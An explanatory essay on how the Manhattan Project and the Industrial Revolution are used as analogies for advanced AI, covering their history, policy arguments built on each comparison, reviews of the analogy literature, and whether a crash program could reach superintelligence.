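# The Manhattan Project and the Industrial Revolution as analogies for advanced AI

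## What were the Manhattan Project and the Industrial Revolution?

The Manhattan Project was the United States program that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian partners, between 1942 and 1946. The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production, steam power and factories that began in Britain around 1760 and led to sustained economic growth. People who argue about advanced AI (systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, and those now approaching that level) often reason from one of these episodes. Those who start from the Manhattan Project tend to expect a state to build a decisive technology in secret, while those who start from the Industrial Revolution tend to expect many private firms to bring about a broad economic change over generations.

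### The atomic bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. In Berlin in December 1938, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when struck by neutrons, the uncharged particles in a nucleus. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled the Nazis, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy each split released, and Frisch named the process fission.

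Each split also releases neutrons, usually two, as Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short history of the program. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction. The reaction produces steady heat if it is controlled and an explosion if it isn't.

The difficulty was obtaining the fuel. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the kind of chain reaction that a bomb needs. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form that can. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant that separates them has to use the tiny difference in weight. The product, enriched uranium, has a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Plutonium was an alternative fuel that avoided this problem. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside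 a nuclear reactor, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the leftover uranium. Glenn Seaborg's research group at Berkeley discovered it in February 1941.

By then President Franklin Roosevelt already knew that an atomic bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build one first, and helped Albert Einstein write to Roosevelt on August 2, 1939. Einstein warned that research on uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs". Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, could not present the letter until October 11. Roosevelt worried at first about where the money would come from, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning and set up a committee. The letter did not start a bomb program, though popular accounts often imply that it did. The historian Alex Wellerstein,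 in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes several rather unproductive years that ended only when optimistic British calculations reached Washington.

The project sped up once the United States entered the war. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, Roosevelt approved production of a bomb on January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. On June 17 he gave the job of building the weapons complex to the Army, whose engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August. Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge in September and by mid-January 1943 had picked the three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee to enrich uranium, Los Alamos in New Mexico to design the weapon, and Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium. The government had committed itself to a bomb more than ten months before anyone had shown that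 a chain reaction would run, which Enrico Fermi's team first did on December 2, 1942, in a reactor under the grandstand of a Chicago sports field.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the bomb continued. On July 16, in a test called Trinity, Los Alamos scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. An American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, and another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9. The two bombs killed many tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians. Japan surrendered five days after the Nagasaki bombing. At the start of 1947, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the project's plants and laboratories.

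The Manhattan Project was a state program, but companies did part of the work. DuPont, a chemical company, built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, puts the number of industrial partners at dozens if not hundreds. The government set the goal, paid about $2 billion and owned the result. It also limited who knew about the project. Most of the workforce did not know what the plants were for, and Roosevelt paid for the early research out of discretionary funds so that nobody would have to defend it before Congress.

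### Cotton, coal and steam

Nobody ordered the Industrial Revolution, so it has no comparable list of dates. Machines changed the cotton industry first. A spinner at a wheel twisted loose fibers into one thread at a time. In the late 1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, perfected the spinning jenny, a hand-turned frame on which one worker could spin many threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, from the same years, ran on water power and was far too large for a cottage. The raw cotton increasingly came from American plantations that relied on enslaved workers.

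Large-scale manufacturing existed before these machines. Merchants had long supplied wool to country families, who wove it at home, and the merchants then sold the cloth in distant markets. The historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor, in the University of Cambridge's "Nation of makers", likens such networks to "factories without machines spread out over hundreds of households". Some of these networks grew into workshops and later into mills. Factories added a shared source of power. A single water wheel or engine could drive many machines, provided that the machines and their operators were under one roof.

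Coal first became important as a household fuel. London grew so fast that it ran short of wood, and by the end of the sixteenth century firewood and charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same heat, as the economic historian Robert Allen recounts on VoxEU. Mines then had to go deeper, and they flooded. Steam engines were first used to pump out the water. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with a jet of water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of fuel, but this hardly mattered at a mine, where coal was almost free. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, moved the cooling into another vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. Over more than a century of such improvements, engineers cut the coal an engine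 burned per horsepower-hour from 45 pounds to 2. Such an efficient engine could be economical far from any mine, in a mill or on a railway or a ship.

Inventors, merchants and small firms brought about the Industrial Revolution without a plan or a director. Inventors borrowed money for trials and hoped to recover it through patents, temporary monopolies that the state granted in return for written descriptions of their inventions. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, reports that 8,328 people took out at least one British patent between 1700 and 1840, but considers this a drastic undercount of inventors because patents were expensive. Many more people adapted and repaired what others had devised. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, studied 759 mechanics and engineers and argued that their small adjustments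 made the famous inventions profitable.

Britain's navy, colonies and trade laws helped create the markets that its manufacturers served, but the state did not choose their machines. The French government tried to, with poor results. In 1771 John Holker, its inspector of foreign manufactures, smuggled a spinning jenny into France, but only large workshops with state support installed jennies there. By the late 1780s France had 900 jennies and England had more than 20,000.

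### Why historians disagree about it

Mokyr's lecture uses the traditional dates, 1760 to 1850. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen ends the period in the middle third of the nineteenth century, when British machines had become efficient enough to be profitable abroad. Shaw-Taylor's group at Cambridge, which has assembled more than 160 million employment records, would move the start back by over a century, because the share of British working men in agriculture fell from 64 percent in 1600 to 42 percent in 1740, before there were any cotton mills. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power's gains came only after 1830, since the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because manufacturing jobs, powered machines and measurable gains arrived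 at different times, and historians date the period by the one they care about most.

Scholars disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Allen emphasizes prices. British wages were among the highest in the world and British coal was the cheapest, so machines that saved labor and burned coal were profitable in Britain but would have lost money in France or India. Inventing them was therefore worthwhile only in Britain. One of Allen's examples is a Burgundy ironworks that the French government sponsored in the 1780s. It had adequate raw materials, plenty of capital and experienced English engineers, but it failed because French coal cost too much. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel economics prize for his account, gives more weight to knowledge and skill. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains his distinction between propositional knowledge (why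 something works) and prescriptive knowledge (how to make it work). For most of history the two developed separately, and inventions did not lead to continuing improvement. Once natural philosophers and craftsmen began to learn from each other, one improvement could lead to the next. On this view, Britain industrialized first because it had artisans and engineers who could turn drawings into working machines, and because its Parliament gave groups threatened by change fewer chances to block it.

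In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) statistically tested rival explanations across the counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had started low and mechanical skills high, and closeness to coal explained little. These findings count against Allen's explanation but probably don't refute it, because he compares Britain with other countries, and a county with low wages by English standards may still have paid well by French ones. Allen also accepts that a skilled population was necessary, and that the steam engine depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure. The remaining dispute is over what Britain had that its rivals lacked. This matters for comparisons with AI because on Allen's account a new technology spreads when prices favor it, and on Mokyr's when enough people have the skill to make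 it work.

### Advanced AI in late 2026

Economists class steam power and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Kishtainy judges that AI is likely to be one too, partly because it may itself be a new method of invention. The atomic bomb produced by the Manhattan Project is not a general-purpose technology because it had only one use, although fission is also used in power stations and medicine.

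Private companies build the most capable AI models. The best known of these frontier AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with other American firms and with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. Each trains its models by repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the system predicts text well and then carries out tasks well. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Most of the expense is for compute, the specialized chips and computing time needed to train a model and then run it for customers.

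Shareholders, lenders and customers pay nearly all of that cost. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and their third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year before. Not all of it is for AI; Amazon's share also covers warehouses. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five technology companies at up to $828 billion and reports that the spending is reducing their cash and unsettling investors. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from private investors, including some of these companies, and rent much of their compute.

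The AI companies sell a general tool. The same model can draft a contract, write software or help a student with chemistry. The public can use it through a free application or a monthly subscription, and other businesses pay to build it into their own products. American government agencies are customers too, but they do not own the leading companies or direct their research.

| | Manhattan Project | Industrial Revolution | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
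|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working atomic bomb, at first for fear that Germany would have one | No common goal; each firm sought profit | AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, with products to sell along the way |
| Leader | The US Army, under General Groves | None | None; rival companies, each with its own management |
| Owner | The US government, with private contractors | Inventors, merchants and mill owners | Private companies and their investors |
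| Duration | Three years from the Army's takeover to the first test | About 1760 to 1850 on the traditional dating | Still under way; OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Secrecy | Extreme; most workers and most of Congress did not know the purpose | Partial; patents described inventions, while firms guarded some methods | Mixed; the products are public, but leading US companies keep most weights and training methods secret |
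| How the result reached users | The military dropped two bombs; the public never had access | Firms sold machines and cheaper goods, first in Britain and later abroad | Companies offer free applications, subscriptions and paid access for other businesses |

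## What do people conclude from each comparison, and how can it be tested?

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb or the steam engine usually have a policy in mind. Sarah O'Connor (2026), a Financial Times columnist, observes that debates about the past often stand in for debates about the future, which helps explain why people still argue over whether the Industrial Revolution did good or harm. But people use each comparison to support opposing policies. Advocates of a government race to build advanced AI cite the bomb, and so do people who want international limits on AI. People cite the Industrial Revolution to argue for leaving AI to private firms, but also for protecting workers from those firms' products.

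### The bomb as a reason to race

The most literal proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least equals people across all intellectual work. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" and that the program would have to run through contracts with AI companies. The commission left the details to the executive branch. Those details matter because the government owned the plants and bombs in 1945, whereas a contract with a frontier AI company could leave the model weights and the profits with the company.

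Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared AI to the Manhattan Project in February 2025, three weeks into the job, on a visit to Los Alamos. Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'* reports his view that coming second in AI would be "equally harrowing". Later that week Wright went to Oak Ridge, where the Nashville radio station WPLN reported him saying, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2." The news that day was that the department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a photograph of Wright addressing the press alongside Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Private companies were already leading Wright's second Manhattan Project, and the government was offering them electricity and scientific partners.

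The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order President Trump signed in November 2025, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models on one platform and to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for it, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. Companies and universities may take part, and the department must write rules on who can own, license and sell the resulting inventions. The order does not mention AGI. By July 2026 the department had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business and technology site, counts 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories and 19 by companies. The Genesis Mission looks more like a large program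 of research grants than like the Manhattan Project, in which General Groves had one product to deliver.

American officials have therefore adopted the urgency of the Manhattan Project but not most of its organization. The historian Adam Tooze, in a column for Caixin (2026), objects that the comparison also reassures people and so sanitizes the danger. Taken literally, the comparison would lead further than these officials have gone, because it is hard to see why a government would leave a weapon on the scale of the bomb in private hands. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War made this a practical question.

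### The bomb as a reason for restraint

Other people conclude from the same history that there should be less racing. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks that the nuclear comparison has displaced all the others and that much of it is misleading, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) keeps one part of it. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and similarly, the head of a frontier AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. Gibbons wants the comparison to draw attention to this concentration of power, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

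In a March article in Foreign Policy, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) of Tufts University argued that AI should be compared with nuclear weapons, and complained that people reflexively compare it with the Industrial Revolution or electrification instead. Chakravorti wrote that AI and nuclear weapons share systemic risk, a need for coordination, and early years full of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Risk and coordination do fit the bomb, but speculation fits the Industrial Revolution better, because the wartime bomb had no shareholders, whereas British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s. Chakravorti has not given up the industrial comparison altogether. Digital Planet's *This Industrial Revolution Is Not Like the Last One* presents a Chakravorti piece in which AI is a catalyst for the next industrial revolution, and countries succeed by investing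 in talent and infrastructure as they adopt it. The two pieces are consistent because one is about catastrophe and the other about competitiveness, and a comparison may suit one question and not the other.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons focus on different parts of the comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI to nuclear winter, the worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, rather than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why physicists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. Some of their reasons closely resemble those of AI developers today. Tallarita infers that someone will very probably build superintelligence (AI that far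 exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task) if it is feasible.

### What people take from industrialization

People who want to leave AI to companies point out that the Industrial Revolution had no plan. Firms found out by trial which machines were profitable, and those that guessed wrong lost their own money. The French government sponsored spinning jennies, but they never caught on as the English ones did. If AI is a similar general-purpose technology, its best uses are just as hard to foresee, and a government that backs one project or company will probably choose badly. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) offers the more general reassurance that technology has made lives better.

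IANS's *AI is a game-changer, but fallout for job market needs deft handling* (2026), from an Indian news agency, warns that technological revolutions do not always bring broad prosperity at once, and calls for care over jobs. Schlott and IANS could both be right, since Schlott considers where a society ends up and IANS considers the people who live through the change. They differ on policy, because a worker who loses a job at fifty gets little from gains that arrive a generation later.

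The industrial comparison can also support the idea of a race. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, the defense analyst Paul Scharre argued that nations rose and fell according to how rapidly they industrialized. Coal and steel production became measures of national power. But this is a race to use machines across a whole economy, and a country could win it without inventing any of them. A government that accepted Scharre's argument would spend less on one secret laboratory and more on getting AI into factories and offices.

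### Fifty-five analogies

The bomb and the Industrial Revolution are two of many analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five groups, according to whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. They include brains, aliens, slaves, judges and pollutants. Maas also noted what each analogy emphasizes to policymakers. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons leads them to think about geopolitics, races between states and the spread of weapons. Comparing it with electricity or the internal combustion engine raises questions about industrial use and how income divides between workers and owners of capital.

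Maas also gathered evidence that such choices affect policy. For more than a decade the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and this supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. The effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, some people read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus. The first group was more inclined to recommend tougher law enforcement, but most of the second group recommended it too.

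People who call AI a second Manhattan Project often go on to predict who will build it, how fast, or what will happen to the country that comes second. Those predictions can turn out false. Maas's view that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, seems right when the analogy is just a label, but it doesn't hold for forecasts like these.

### Forty-three studies of the nuclear comparison

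*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) makes the best case that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ greatly. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that tried to learn about AI risks or governance from the nuclear domain, and followed up their reference lists. Hatz kept 43 works, excluding those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing international law to particular uses of AI.

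Studies comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists tried to keep fission research secret and statesmen considered giving up national control of the bomb. The second is strategy between rival powers. Most of these studies reject the term "arms race" for competition in AI because AI has too many civilian uses, but they still draw on arms race theory. In one such model, work on safety can increase the danger because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. The third area is international institutions, where the IAEA is both the most popular model and the most criticized. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where studies draw lessons from nuclear power stations about inspection, liability and accident reporting. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic.

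Critics of the nuclear comparison usually point out that AI is software, that private firms lead it, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful in three ways without being a close match. First, it can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Second, it can supply warnings. Third, it can widen the range of options people take seriously, because a proposal for an international monopoly on AI chips sounds less outlandish to someone who knows that Niels Bohr took the idea of international control to Churchill and Roosevelt.

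Hatz is surely right about concepts and options, which need only be worth thinking about, but warnings also have to be right about causes. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the 43 works, warn against AI proposals that would lock in one country's lead, because the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan that it saw as an attempt to do that. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in another, attribute the plan's failure to several causes, including the emerging Cold War, secrecy and domestic politics. The warning applies to AI only if Soviet suspicion was a main reason the plan failed and governments today would react in the same way. The case against an "IAEA for AI" also depends on a cause. Inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium, which is a physical substance, so one cause of the agency's successes would be missing for AI. In both examples the critics are reasoning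 about causes, although they describe what they are doing as comparison.

The selection also favors Hatz's conclusion. A scholar who thought the comparison worthless would have little reason to study a nuclear case in detail and draw recommendations from it, so few such scholars could appear among the 43. The review therefore shows how people use the comparison when they find it useful, but not how often it misleads.

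Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, argues that the right precedent depends on the characteristics of AI. If AI poses serious risks, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little risk, the looser arrangements used for the internet would be enough. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, Vermeer proposes genetic engineering as the precedent. A model may cost billions to train on chips that inspectors could count, then move into a different category if someone publishes its weights.

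### The causal test

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for a plausible argument from analogy. In the familiar case, the features it shares with the new case must be clearly connected, often causally, to the outcome that the argument carries over. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. Counting similarities isn't enough, since any two things are alike in countless ways. Many differences can be harmless, but a single one can defeat the argument if it removes something the connection needs.

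A historical precedent can be tested by asking what caused the outcome in the past case and whether the same cause is at work in AI. For example, Robert Allen argues that low wages made spinning jennies unprofitable in France, whoever promoted them. If he is right, the French government's failure to spread them is weak evidence against government planning, in the eighteenth century or now. Joel Mokyr's explanation emphasizes skilled mechanics, and someone who prefers it would draw a different lesson for AI from the same case.

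Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, recommended a simpler routine in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before acting on a precedent, they advised, officials should write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what is merely presumed, then list the likenesses and differences between then and now. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, which began when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Officials who had 1918 in mind persuaded President Ford to try to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government stopped, after reports of paralysis in some of them, and the pandemic never came. The resemblance between the viruses was a fair inference at the time, but officials had only presumed that the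 new one would spread. Neustadt and May's lists work well alongside Bartha's requirements, because the search for a cause shows which of the listed differences matter.

Neither method solves the problem that each precedent happened only once. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe, who point out that the early nuclear period is a sample of one. The Manhattan Project had a war, a feared enemy, a huge budget, exceptional scientists and General Groves. Because all of these were present together, the project's success alone does not show which were necessary.

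Comparisons within each case help somewhat. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda could treat the counties of England as separate observations, though the counties traded with one another and copied each other's machines. The American bomb program can be compared with later ones in other countries. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, but both already knew that one would work, and the Soviet Union had spies in the American project. People also tend to choose analogies from the efforts they remember as successes. President Nixon too appealed to the effort that had split the atom when he asked Congress in 1971 for a campaign to cure cancer, but people don't now call for a "war on cancer" for AI.

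### An example: three years to superintelligence

One could argue that because the bomb took three years once funded, superintelligence will too. Wright came close to this argument at Los Alamos, saying that the Manhattan Project had come together in two and a half years and that AI was the next one, but gave no date for AI.

The three years run from the Army's takeover in the summer of 1942 to the Trinity test in July 1945. Counting from Einstein's letter would give almost six. The words "once funded" justify the later start, but they also imply that money was the main thing missing and that, once it came, the bomb took only as long as construction did. That is about half of the explanation for the bomb. Money produced results so quickly because physicists had already estimated how much uranium-235 a weapon needed. The largest remaining task was to produce the fuel, and a rich government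 could build several kinds of plant at once to do it.

The argument therefore needs several things to be true of AI.

| What helped make three years enough for the bomb | What would have to be true of superintelligence | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money had been short, and then became plentiful | Lack of money is what holds it back | Doubtful; the largest technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI |
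| Physicists could estimate the fuel required | Researchers can estimate the compute and data required | They can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but have no accepted way to convert that into superintelligence |
| The biggest remaining job was to build plants | The biggest remaining job is to build data centers | Disputed; some researchers expect present methods to suffice with more compute, and others expect to need new ideas |
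| One explosion settled whether it worked | One test could settle whether it has arrived | No agreed test exists |

Money is the biggest problem for the comparison because it gives no clear start date for the three years. If they began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they ended in November 2025 without superintelligence. If they began with the spending of 2026, they end in 2029. The history of the Manhattan Project gives no reason to prefer either start date.

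A defender could answer that present methods are enough, that companies have only now begun to spend on the necessary scale, and that data centers take about three years to build and fill. Those claims might be true, but they are about AI, so the evidence for them would have to come from chip deliveries and the measured progress of models. Anyone who had that evidence could make the forecast without the Manhattan Project analogy.

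Although the argument fails, superintelligence could still arrive less than three years after any of these starting dates. AI models can already write software, including software for AI research, so each model may speed up work on the next, whereas a half-finished bomb was no help to the physicists at Los Alamos. But a missing idea could also delay superintelligence for decades.

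## Could a crash program build advanced AI?

A crash program spends heavily and urgently on several methods at once to reach one defined goal. The Manhattan Project is the usual example, and people who want a crash program for AI generally assume that money and urgency would work as well for AI as they did for the atomic bomb. Whether they would depends on what kind of problems remain.

### How the Manhattan Project worked

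In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that 10 kilograms of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would cause an enormous explosion. Its calculations revived the American effort. That November an American committee put the amount at 2 to 100 kilograms, a wide range that still gave engineers a quantity to aim for.

In the spring of 1942, nobody knew which way of making the fuel would work. Gosling describes four methods under consideration. Gaseous diffusion pumped a uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more readily. The electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter ones more. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. Centrifuges spun the gas so that the heavier molecules moved outward. The fourth method was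 to make plutonium in reactors. The committee in charge could not choose among them, so on May 23 it recommended pushing all four toward full production.

In November the project's leaders canceled the centrifuge because Westinghouse's model kept shaking apart. They moved the other three methods straight to full-size plants, skipping the pilot plants manufacturers normally use to find mistakes. Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant on December 1, the day before Fermi's reactor first ran.

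These shortcuts caused a lot of trouble. The first electromagnetic units at Oak Ridge short-circuited in late 1943 because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil, and Groves had to send the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. Meanwhile, workers were building the gaseous diffusion plant even though nobody could yet make a usable barrier for it. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, drew Groves's attention to thermal diffusion, a method the project had passed over but the Navy had kept developing. It concentrated the lighter uranium near the hot wall of a tall column. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 of these columns running. None of the three uranium methods could produce enough bomb fuel by itself in time, so Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, combined them, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into another.

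The plutonium work came closer to failure. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium down a gun barrel into another. But plutonium made in a reactor turned out to contain plutonium-240, a form that splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These would have started the reaction too early and melted the two pieces before they met. On July 17, 1944, the project abandoned the plutonium gun. That left implosion, in which explosives placed around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly until a chain reaction begins. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been testing the idea in relative obscurity, and the mathematician John von Neumann had persuaded Oppenheimer in late 1943 that it deserved more effort. Oppenheimer now reorganized the laboratory around it. A year later, the Trinity test detonated an implosion device.

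Hanford had a similar escape. Its first large reactor started up in September 1944 and shut down within two days because the reaction produced xenon, which absorbed neutrons. DuPont's engineers had put in extra fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the engineers were too cautious, and the added fuel made up for the neutrons lost to the xenon. Groves could overcome surprises like these because he had paid for alternatives and spare capacity before he knew which he would need.

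### What it cost

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Of that, 63 percent went to Oak Ridge, 21 percent to Hanford, and 4 percent ($74 million) to Los Alamos. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) concludes from these figures that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Almost three-quarters of the spending went on building and equipping the sites rather than running them.

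The Manhattan Project cost far more than planned. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, later guessed $400 million, and the final cost was about $2 billion, as Wellerstein notes in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists.

The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Far more people than that worked on the project at some point, because so many quit or lost their jobs. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in 250. Los Alamos employed at most a couple of thousand of them.

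### When a crash program pays

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) examine whether money could speed up AI in the same way. They use "runway" to mean the final stretch of a technology's development, when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and the remaining questions are clear enough for a huge engineering effort to answer within a few years.

Extra money achieves little until researchers know how to divide up the work. Levin and Maas suggest that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to do this. They describe such a problem as having a small "surface area", meaning that only a few people can usefully work on it at once, since each step depends on a new idea. The surface area grows as theorists break the problem into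 parts that separate teams can tackle at the same time.

Governments can misjudge whether a crash program would work. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on a program that Levin and Maas regard as an early attempt at AGI. They think DARPA wrongly believed that AGI was close enough for such a program to succeed.

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists did not yet know whether plutonium gave off neutrons when it split, which a plutonium bomb required. DuPont, which had great expertise in building chemical plants, had reported in November 1942 that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was at best possible, but unlikely. So a crash program can evidently start before all the science is known, as long as it has other approaches to fall back on, and even a well-informed company can fail to recognize that such a program could succeed.

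In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI had not reached its runway. Their main evidence was how companies and governments were behaving. Almost no leading laboratory said it had a complete plan for AGI. None had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. There was also no sign that any government had begun a giant project.

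The evidence about money has since reversed. This alone doesn't show that AI is now on the runway, because today's models sell, and a company could build data centers to serve its customers without believing that AGI was near.

The technical record is better evidence. Levin and Maas allowed that AI might already have been on its runway in 2020, and that a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, might mostly have needed to be larger. Companies have since trained much larger models, which write software and solve mathematical problems far beyond GPT-3's ability. But size was not enough. Companies also learned to train models on human ratings of their answers and then, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to reward them for reasoning their way to answers that a computer could check. These methods could be seen as new ideas or as work that well-paid engineers can reliably do. For reasoning models,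 it seems more like reliable engineering, since DeepSeek published a rival to o1 within months.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that the growth in computing, data, power and investment can probably continue until 2030. If so, AI meets Levin and Maas's condition for continuing to improve models of the present kind. Whether it meets the condition for superintelligence is unknown, because nobody can list the remaining problems and assign them to contractors, as Groves did.

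### Martin and Halina's five differences

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) listed what the bomb project had and AI lacked. Some of those differences no longer hold.

Martin and Halina first argued that the Manhattan Project could draw on about fifty years of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Nobody understands them now either, but that looks less important than it did. Companies have improved their models for years without a theory of why they work so well, just as engineers improved steam engines for over a century before thermodynamics explained them. Without a theory, though, it is harder to predict where the improvement will stop. Martin and Halina also understated how much new physics the project needed, as the trouble with plutonium-240 shows.

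Their point about the goal has held up better. Everyone at Trinity knew that the bomb had worked, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. A government could get around this by choosing a narrower target, such as a system that can do all the work of an AI company's research staff, but it would then have to avoid adding others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes how the federal government tried to solve the energy crisis of the 1970s through research. The program was supposed to make energy cheaper, cleaner and more varied at once, and private buyers had to want the results. Over 35 years it cost more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project after inflation, and people generally consider it less successful. AI development also has several aims and depends on private buyers.

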